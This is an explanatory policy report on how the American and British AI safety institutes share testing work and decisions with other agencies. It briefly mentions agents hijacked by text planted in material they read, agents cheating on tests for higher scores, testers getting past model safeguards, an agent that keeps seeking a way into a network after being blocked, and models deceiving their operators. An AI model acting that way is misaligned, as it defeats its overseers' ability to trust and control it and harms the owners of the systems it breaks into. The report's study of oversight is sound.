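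Most agencies need this help because published scores can mislead buyers. In a slide presentation to its outside advisers, NIST (2026) warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt their methods. The center had built a copy of an office software suite with thousands of realistic files and used it to study how an attacker could hijack an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, by planting text in material the agent reads. It also published research on agents that cheat on standard tests to get higher scores.

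The center has a say in how models are tested, but the agency still decides what to buy. Suppose a pensions agency wants a model to summarise claims. GSA can offer several on USAi, and the center's guidance can explain how to test them on real claims. The agency can then choose the model that did worse on the test, perhaps because it is cheaper or because the staff already know it. Neither announcement guarantees the center a part in that decision or requires the agency to tell the center what it bought or why.

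Memorandums of this kind usually let either side withdraw, and neither agency announced an end date or a penalty for leaving. Neglect is probably a bigger danger than formal withdrawal. GSA described the aim as helping agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence", and an agency head who has promised speed will be tempted to skip a slow test. The center may not push back very hard, since its list of focus areas in March 2026 began with the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy.

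Even so, this modest agreement may affect more purchases than a published evaluation of a famous model. If the expansion goes to plan, over 40 agencies will use USAi, and a good checklist built into the platform would reach all of them. GSA could also keep models off USAi until they passed the center's tests. That would give the center real influence over which models agencies use, but GSA would hold the power and could drop the requirement at any time.

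### The TRAINS Taskforce

Some questions take more than two agencies to answer. To find out whether a model helps someone build a radiological weapon, testers need access to the model, a sound way of measuring its answers and experts who know which answers are correct. In the United States, the center has the access and the measurement methods, but most of the experts work for the energy and defence departments.

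The US institute founded and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up on 20 November 2024 to bring federal agencies together. It was carrying out the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued four weeks earlier.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

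- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA);
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, one of which was PNNL (2024), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency;
- the National Institutes of Health, part of the health department.

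NIST's March 2026 presentation listed only the founding members, but by May the group had participants from more than ten agencies. Either the group grew that spring or some newer participants prefer not to be named.

Members contribute specialists, equipment and computing. They develop new test methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks together, and hold red-teaming exercises, in which specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. The work covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

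The public knows very little about the taskforce's results. One of its three stated goals is to pass findings to the national security agencies for use in their own work. In the March presentation, NIST credited the center with reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a technical blog on hijacked agents and draft guidelines for automated evaluations, but it attributed no publication to the taskforce. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public set of exam questions on nuclear weapons would itself be dangerous. But it also prevents outsiders from telling how much the taskforce has done.

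As chair of the group, the center can propose what to test and gets to know the people in each agency who understand the subject. NIST calls the center a "central hub" for model testing across government. The center has $10 million a year, and the use of ten national laboratories is worth far more to it than anything it could build with that budget.

The chair has no authority outside the meetings, however. The center cannot order the Department of Defense to lend a chemist or make a laboratory run a test it has no time for. Each member reports the findings to superiors, who decide for themselves what to do. If a joint test finds that a model is very good at breaking into networks, the NSA might want to use the model, while the Department of Homeland Security might want to warn companies about it. Neither agency would have to explain its decision to the center.

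Chairing one group does not guarantee the center a place in the next. The White House left the center out of Gold Eagle, its programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, even though the center had by then led a group that included the main cyber agencies for more than a year and a half. Members of a group may also learn enough from the joint work to do their own testing, and would then need the center less.

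TRAINS has nevertheless lasted. The institute founded it fifteen days after the 2024 presidential election. The incoming administration renamed the institute and rewrote its mission, but kept the taskforce and let it grow. One likely reason is that every member benefits from it without giving up any authority. That also makes it easy to end. The Department of Commerce could stop convening it, or the members could send increasingly junior people until the meetings no longer mattered.

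### A team on criminal misuse

Britain's institute has gone further with the Home Office, through the criminal misuse team that ministers announced when they renamed the institute. Kyle (2025) told parliament that the team would "work jointly with the Home Office" on crime and security research. The initiative therefore came from Kyle, the technology secretary.

The research seems to be more of a joint effort than the staffing. The AI Security Institute advertised for a team leader, a research scientist and a research engineer among its own vacancies. According to its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, experts on serious crime and national security elsewhere in government inform the team's approach.

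The team starts by dividing a crime into stages and asking where AI would help the criminal most. A romance scammer, for instance, has to find a target, write convincing messages for weeks, perhaps fake a video call, and then collect the money and move it. AI might help a great deal with the messages but hardly at all with moving the money. The crime experts are most useful at this point, because without them the testers could spend months testing AI on a stage that criminals already find easy.

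The researchers then test what models can do at the critical stages, including with images, sound and video. Specialists play criminals and look for new ways to misuse a model, and the team uses what they find to design automated tests. The team also analyses anonymised public data on how people use AI, which can reveal attempts to get round safeguards. It planned to extend the tests to consumer apps built on the models, such as image-editing programs.

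The Home Office can use or ignore the resulting evidence. The institute says the work is meant to support "future decision-making" and that it is exploring possible measures, some built into models and others applied when companies deploy them. If the team found that voice cloning had made a certain fraud much easier, the Home Office could propose a new offence, ask the police to warn the public or do nothing. Kyle's statement did not require it to reply. Either side could also end the arrangement by moving its staff to other work, without asking parliament.

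The team is also limited to studying how criminals use AI, and Kyle gave it no role in checking the AI that the police use. The Home Office gets help against offenders without having to accept scrutiny of its own systems, which may be one reason the two bodies found it easy to agree.

### Lending people

Governments can also connect two bodies through secondment, a temporary posting of staff from one to the other. The person normally remains employed by the first body while the second directs their daily work. A fraud investigator on loan to an institute could correct a flawed test before anyone runs it. A tester on loan to a ministry could explain to its buyers, before they sign a contract, that a model scored well because the test was easy. Reports rarely convey such knowledge well, and they almost never show which official makes the decision.

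The host controls how much a seconded employee sees. For example, it can invite a seconded tester to the meeting where it chooses a supplier, or exclude them. Seconded staff may also have divided loyalties, particularly if their next promotion depends on the body that sent them. Either body can usually end the secondment early, and most of the contacts are lost when the employee leaves.

Lending staff is harder for a small institute than for a large ministry. In March 2026, NIST asked its outside advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster, so the center probably had few people to spare. The reported plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House would create the same problem, whether or not the government called it a secondment. The White House would get better advice, but the center would have fewer experienced leaders to run the tests that advice depends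 on.

### Working with the defence laboratory and the cyber agency

In his statement, Kyle also named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which is the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that acts as the state's technical authority on cyber security. The government has published much less about how these partnerships divide work than about the criminal misuse team.

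Dstl would probably contribute its expertise in chemical and biological weapons. It has worked on defence against them for decades at Porton Down, its laboratory in Wiltshire. Its scientists can judge whether a model's advice on making such a weapon would work, which most AI researchers cannot. But they work for the Ministry of Defence, which decides how much of their time and knowledge to share. Kyle's announcement gave the institute no role in approving the armed forces' own AI systems.

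The work with the NCSC became more urgent in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that an AI agent would breach Britain's defences too. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC, the institute and the culture department, which now covers cyber policy, would develop ways for government to respond to such incidents. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* quotes Narayan as wanting them to look in particular at how to contain an incident and support the people affected. All three bodies put their names to the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

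If an AI agent that a company uses to order supplies got into a hospital's network, one body would not be enough to handle it. The NCSC would know how to find the security hole and help the hospital close it. The institute might know from its tests whether the model tends to look for another way in after the first is blocked. Someone would then have to decide whether the hospital should disconnect its systems and whether the developer should shut the agent down for every customer. The plan did not settle who would make either decision, and it gave neither the institute nor the NCSC a new power to order a shutdown.

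The institute also has to learn about an incident before it can help. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a parliamentarian asked the government in March 2026 how the institute received systematic information about incidents with autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. In October the government was still working on an answer. Narayan promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, that would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

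Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services. The AI safety institute would then hear from the hospital but perhaps never from the company whose agent broke in, which holds the records of what the agent did. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security firm Manifold Security, wants any reporting duty to come with monitoring of agents while they run, because victims and developers often discover these breaches months later.

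Polo's criticism seems right about the institute's powers, but the government has acted quickly on security flaws in its own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran internal events at which staff used frontier models to find more than 400 software flaws in public systems, which departments then fixed. A central monitoring service had helped cut the time for fixing a known weakness from 50 days to eight. In these cases the government owned the faulty systems, the finding was specific and the remedy was usually obvious. A finding that a model sometimes deceives its operators has none of these advantages, and the department that receives it may not know what to do next.

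Narayan also announced that he, the cyber minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra and the security minister Dan Jarvis would lead the further search for flaws in government systems. They sit in different departments, and sharing the lead might bring those departments together. But if two of the ministers disagree about an urgent repair, the third has no obvious authority to settle the disagreement.

### Who has a seat at the centre

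Disputes of this sort normally go to the head of government, and in 2026 both countries created bodies at that level to coordinate AI policy. An institute with a seat on such a body could learn of plans early and object before ministers commit to them.

President Trump announced the leadership of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*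 (2026).

None of these six officials comes from the Department of Commerce. Yet *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the department manages the government's voluntary reviews of the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The task force may have other members and can ask the center for advice, but the center has no announced seat.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to complete its work. At its first official meeting it agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The council may well consult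 the center's staff, who already work on much of this, but the center will not decide which of its findings go into the report.

Those findings would reach a divided group. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Michael is wary of anything that might slow development. Kupor told an interviewer that the force was considering how government could verify companies' safety claims, and said, "We're not just going to sit around and wait." MeriTalk reports that he discussed using outside auditors who would report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and enforce the law, although the center would be an obvious choice to verify the claims. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in an Associated Press interview what role would be left for government testing if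 companies also hired their own evaluators.

The Department of Justice set up an internal task force, announced on 5 November, as its main point of contact with the force. The memorandum behind it also tells prosecutors and other units to notify the internal task force, when it asks, before they bring charges in a case involving AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department thus created a written right to be informed before a decision, without a vote in Congress. The Department of Commerce could do the same for its center, for instance by requiring export officials to notify the center before they restrict a model.

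On 23 September, the British government linked its AI Security Institute to the prime minister's AI Taskforce by making Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), does not name the taskforce's members or give Leung a vote, but her two roles allow her to take test results to the taskforce while its plans can still change. No one at the US center has a comparable published role.

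This is a weaker link than the one it replaced. At the end of September, Leung gave up her full-time jobs as the prime minister's adviser and the institute's chief technology officer for personal reasons, and she added a part-time fellowship at Stanford University to her new roles. The government promised to appoint another adviser to the prime minister but did not say that this person would come from the institute. The institute has no seat of its own on the taskforce, so it could lose its representation there if Leung leaves. Holding both positions could also make her less independent, since as vice-chair she may have to judge the safety of a policy she recommended as adviser.

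The table shows where each tool falls on the scale of decision rights. None of the tools gives an institute more than a consultative role in another body's decisions.

| Tool | Decision at stake | Informed? | Consulted? | Answered, must agree or decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum between the US center and GSA | Which AI systems agencies buy | No guarantee | Yes, on test methods | No |
| TRAINS Taskforce | What security agencies do about a finding | No guarantee | Yes, through joint assessments | No |
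| Criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Crime policy and policing | No guarantee | Yes, through research | No |
| UK institute's work with Dstl | How the Ministry of Defence uses shared research | No guarantee | Possibly; terms unpublished | No |
| Plan for AI agent incidents, with the NCSC | How government contains an incident | Probably, once the details are settled | Yes, on the design of the response | Not so far |
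| Secondment | Whatever the host is deciding | In practice, if the host allows it | If the host asks | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI policy recommendations to the president | No announced right | No announced right | No |
| UK AI Taskforce | AI plans at the centre of government | In practice, through Leung | In practice, through Leung | No |

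## From a test result to a decision on releasing a model

In Britain and the United States, the company that built a new model normally decides whether to release it to the public, and government testers may or may not have seen it first. When testers are involved, the process has four steps: the company grants access, the institute tests the model, the company and officials receive the findings, and someone decides what to do about them. Most of the people who can stop the process work outside the institute.

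### Four steps and who can stop them

The US center, CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations, which seem to include tests both before and after release, based on NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total therefore does not show how often the center tested a model early enough to affect its launch.

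The company decides whether to take part in testing, which version to hand over and how early. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release, which worried officials in Whitehall, who had no power to demand the model.

Developers often give the US center versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A tester who meets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave both institutes versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could first develop attacks on the unprotected models and then refine them against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them documents on how the safeguards worked and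 what weaknesses it knew of, and let them try new safeguards before release, so they could do much more than an outsider with an ordinary account.

Experts from other agencies may join the center's tests, and the agreements allow for testing in classified facilities. But NIST did not announce any promise by the companies to wait for the results, so a company may be free to release a model during an evaluation.

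The findings go to the company, which can fix the fault, and to officials, who can warn others or prepare defences. Repairs are voluntary, and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. The center's superiors can also keep findings from the public. In June, the White House reportedly told the center to stop publishing.

The company then decides whether to release the model. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could influence how and when a model came out. Companies sometimes delay releases themselves. On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying Astra 6.1 because it had not met safety standards in internal testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). A government finding could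 lead to a similar delay only if the company agreed with it.

The commerce secretary can impose export controls on AI models, a power the center lacks. On 12 June Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or transferring them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and to access to them as an unprecedented step.

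| Step | Who acts | Who can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The company hands over a model | The company, by refusing or by waiting until after release |
| Testing | The institute, sometimes with other agencies | The company, by withdrawing access; the institute's superiors, by giving it other work |
| Reporting | The institute informs the company and officials | The institute's superiors, by restricting who sees the findings |
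| Decision | The company releases, changes or withholds the model | The company; in the United States also the commerce secretary, through export controls |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the House of Lords

The UK institute had tested both of these models before Anthropic launched them. On 16 June 2026, four days after Lutnick's letter, the House of Lords discussed the outcome of the tests. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Hansard, parliament's official record. One member said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of both models, including some that could expose dangerous information, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The member asked the government to give the institute legal power to delay such launches.

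The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch, but neither confirmed nor denied what the member said the institute had found. The minister said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators because of the risks, particularly from Mythos, and added that many basic security measures make the new capabilities less effective. In response to the request for new powers, the minister said existing regulators knew the risks in their own sectors best.

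Another member asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was closing a known way around Fable's safeguards. The minister replied that the institute gives developers feedback and publishes its findings, and declined to discuss American export decisions. The Lords therefore did not learn what Anthropic had fixed before release.

Anthropic's statements and press coverage show that the company had safeguards at launch and strengthened them later, but not whether it had dealt with the UK institute's findings before release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the model launched with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used, and that Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the preceding month to double the number of researchers and engineers. Fable blocked cybersecurity tasks or passed them to a less powerful model, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model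 released to public*. One safeguard looked for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity, and a separate program then checked further. When Anthropic brought Fable back after the suspension, it added a new filter, which also flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests.

The claim in the Lords does not prove the release was reckless. Skilled testers have found ways past the safeguards of other models too, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The risk depends on how much time and skill the attack takes, whether the company would notice it, and what the attacker would gain. A weakness that takes a specialist team several weeks to exploit is less urgent than one anybody can exploit by copying an attack from a website. The minister gave the Lords none of these details, so peers could not judge whether Anthropic had taken a reasonable risk.

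Some of the institute's results reached the public through Anthropic. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the company's system card, a technical report on the models, included independent tests by the UK institute. This is useful to readers, but it leaves the developer with a large say in which government findings they see and how those findings are presented.

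### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In the United States, President Trump had already given security agencies a formal role in the process. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), established a secret test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary system for giving the government early access to the strongest models.

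Section 3 of the order gave the treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The defence secretary was to act through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). All three had to consult the White House and the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. NIST, the US center's parent agency, therefore has a right to be consulted about the test, but the order does not name the center.

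The director of the NSA then makes the "determination". The wording is somewhat unclear about whether this means setting the threshold, deciding which models pass it, or both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes it to mean deciding which models qualify. On any reading, NIST is not on the list of officials the director must consult.

| Body | Writing the test and designing the access system | Making the determination |
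|---|---|---|
| NSA, for the defence secretary | Shares responsibility | Decides |
| CISA, for the homeland security secretary | Shares responsibility | Consulted |
| Treasury | Shares responsibility | No stated role |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology assistant | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST, for the commerce secretary | Consulted | No stated role |
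| US center | Not named | Not named |

Under the voluntary system, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get access, which may be well before public release. If a company planned to release a model to selected banks and software firms on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, officials could have access from 30 January, two months before the public.

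An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That draft also had officials consult the director of NIST without going through the commerce secretary. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), Trump was about to sign it in May but cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight. Sacks welcomed the final version because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The shorter period makes companies more likely to volunteer, but it gives testers less time to find a fault and developers even less time to repair it.

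The order also says that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is narrower than the explicit prohibition Defense One describes, because it limits only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Ten days later Lutnick used export controls to demand a licence from Anthropic. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore knows that the government has other ways to restrict it.

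Officials finished the details by the deadline at the start of August but did not publish them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Sources told Mitchell that the system covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part. The White House encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get but leaves less room for major changes.

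In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not say which companies were taking part, and it was unclear whether the system was fully running. Curi reported that by the autumn the Department of Commerce, which houses the center, was managing voluntary reviews of the top models. The department therefore kept a practical role, even though the order gave the determination to the NSA.

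### Should security agencies lead?

The idea of giving security agencies this work predates the order. In May the White House's cyber office was developing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, which is close to what Trump signed.

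The main argument for NSA testing is the agency's knowledge of real attacks. A civilian tester can measure whether a model finds a flaw in a sample program. The NSA can also judge whether the flaw would matter in a military network and whether a foreign intelligence service could already exploit it. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Few of the results could safely appear in a public test. Keeping a benchmark secret also makes it harder for developers to train a model on its questions.

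That experience also gives the NSA an interest in the outcome. A separate June directive required defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. An agency that wants a strong hacking model for its own use may have less reason to press the developer to weaken it. There is no public evidence that this has affected a test, but the secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

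Developers may also be unable to challenge the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), said that a company can decline to share its model but "can't decline the label". Under the order, officials are to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and companies gain no right they could enforce in court. But the order attaches no penalty to the label. Koopman's objection becomes more serious if customers, insurers or other agencies start to treat covered models differently.

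Others worry about favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, said that if the government helps choose early users, the administration could use that role against companies it is in conflict with. The concern is reasonable because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that smaller companies outside the August briefing might not join because they knew too little about the terms.

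Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. She argued that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation as saying that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called the system a "de facto licensing regime", while Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Both criticisms could be right, because the order could be weak against a large company that refuses to take part and still put pressure on a smaller one that needs federal contracts.

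The case for the NSA is strongest on the design of cyber tests and much weaker on biology, chemistry and loss of human control, where the NSA has no obvious advantage and the order requires no benchmark. A model that gave unusually good help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not cross a threshold based only on cyber capabilities. The center would be better placed to catch such a model because it also tests for biological and chemical risks. The need for secret tests also doesn't explain why the NSA should decide without consulting NIST, since the center's staff already take part in classified testing.

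### The September accord and outside auditors

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on how companies check their own models and the order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The order also called for a draft legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Neither change affects who tests a model or who may release it.

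Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page accord with Trump. It recommends four layers of protection inside and around each company:

- technical controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor that checks the same controls;
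- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes the support for outside auditors as a change for the administration. Its officials had distrusted many of the likely auditors because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

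The accord gives the US center no stated role. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a test method, and the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought it better than companies grading only their own. It is probably an improvement, but companies that write the standards together may leave out a test that most of them would fail.

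An auditor and a government tester would also do somewhat different work. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls operate properly. An auditor might confirm that a filter runs on every request and that staff investigate its alarms. A government tester can check whether a determined attacker could get past the filter, and whether the model could help someone build a weapon without the filter. Testing for weapons knowledge may require classified information that a private firm does not have. The center can also run the same test on models from several companies, while an auditor may see only its client's.

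The center and the auditors could support each other. Some potential auditors have already met the center, Eastland notes, and the center could help them choose methods or check the quality of their work. California passed laws in September that create a system for validating AI auditors, which is one example of a public role in this market. But if the federal government leaves auditing entirely to companies, they may come to see the center's tests as unnecessary. The accord does not require them to share an auditor's report with the center.

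The accord and the center's agreements also cover different sets of companies, so neither gives a complete list of those that submit to outside checks. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers whose testing agreements the center had announced by May. Microsoft has such an agreement but did not sign the accord.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

In the most sensitive case so far, OpenAI and Anthropic found the problem themselves and took it to the government. On 5 December 2026 they announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

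OpenAI and Anthropic had reported the cryptography findings promptly to "the US government" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, but did not say which offices they had told. The NSA has the clearest public role of any agency. It warned that the discoveries posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, and set out steps for moving to the newer standards. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that on 2 December US security agencies called for rapid upgrades in government and business.

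No public evidence shows that the US center was involved. The companies did not mention it, and they mentioned NIST only as the publisher of the unaffected standards. The center may have helped privately, since it tests models for both companies and chairs a taskforce that includes the NSA. But if the companies went straight to the NSA, they bypassed the office that the Department of Commerce calls industry's "primary point of contact" for testing commercial AI. That would be understandable for a discovery about codes, because the NSA is the government's main authority on breaking them.

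The NSA did not control what the companies did next either. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, and the NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about it. AFP understood that the companies were continuing their tests. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, but they restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

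## When defence and interior ministries deploy AI themselves

A ministry that buys a model has to decide whether it is good enough for a particular job, such as finding tanks in drone footage or matching a suspect's face to a police photograph. An institute's general tests cannot answer that question. Defence and interior ministries normally write the requirement, choose the supplier, arrange the testing and sign the approval themselves, and the main American military rules give the US center no role in this process.

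### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than having a person approve every shot.

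If the US Army wants a drone that searches a valley for enemy tanks and attacks them on its own, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development starts. They check that the design keeps commanders in control and limits the danger to people and objects that are not targets. If the drone cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or request an operator's input. Before they approve it, the project also needs a test plan and a preliminary review by Pentagon lawyers.

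Testers then try the drone in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and look for unplanned behaviour. They also have to show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers complete their review. Before the Army can field the drone, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. If a later change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings makes the drone substantially different from the approved version, the senior review starts again.

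Each of these officials has a right of concurrence, and all of them work for the Pentagon. So do the members of the working group that advises them. Members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, and they come from a fixed list of offices that includes the department's AI office and its independent test office. A tester from the US center would meet the employment condition, but the center is not on the list.

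Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles, but both still need testing and a legal review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need.

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest. In June President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, so some of these details may have changed since September. The directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

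A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives each defense secretary a regular chance to loosen the rules. A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. Gallego asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

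### AI that is not a weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or any AI outside a weapon system. It therefore does not require senior review of a language model that summarises intelligence reports, even if a commander reads the summary before choosing targets.

Much of the Pentagon's AI is of this kind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how the department oversees its AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of reported uses at 378 as of February 2026. One is Maven, which detects and identifies objects in images and video and points analysts to unusual activity.

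The department relies on a policy it calls Responsible AI for these systems. It adopted ethical principles in 2020, added six "tenets" on matters such as testing and oversight in 2021, and drew up a list of 64 tasks in 2022. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies must carry it out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

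GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, which included automatic target recognition and tools for tactical decisions. Most had at least begun to follow the tenets. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, so they had probably not planned for it. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the answers do not show how common these problems are across the department.

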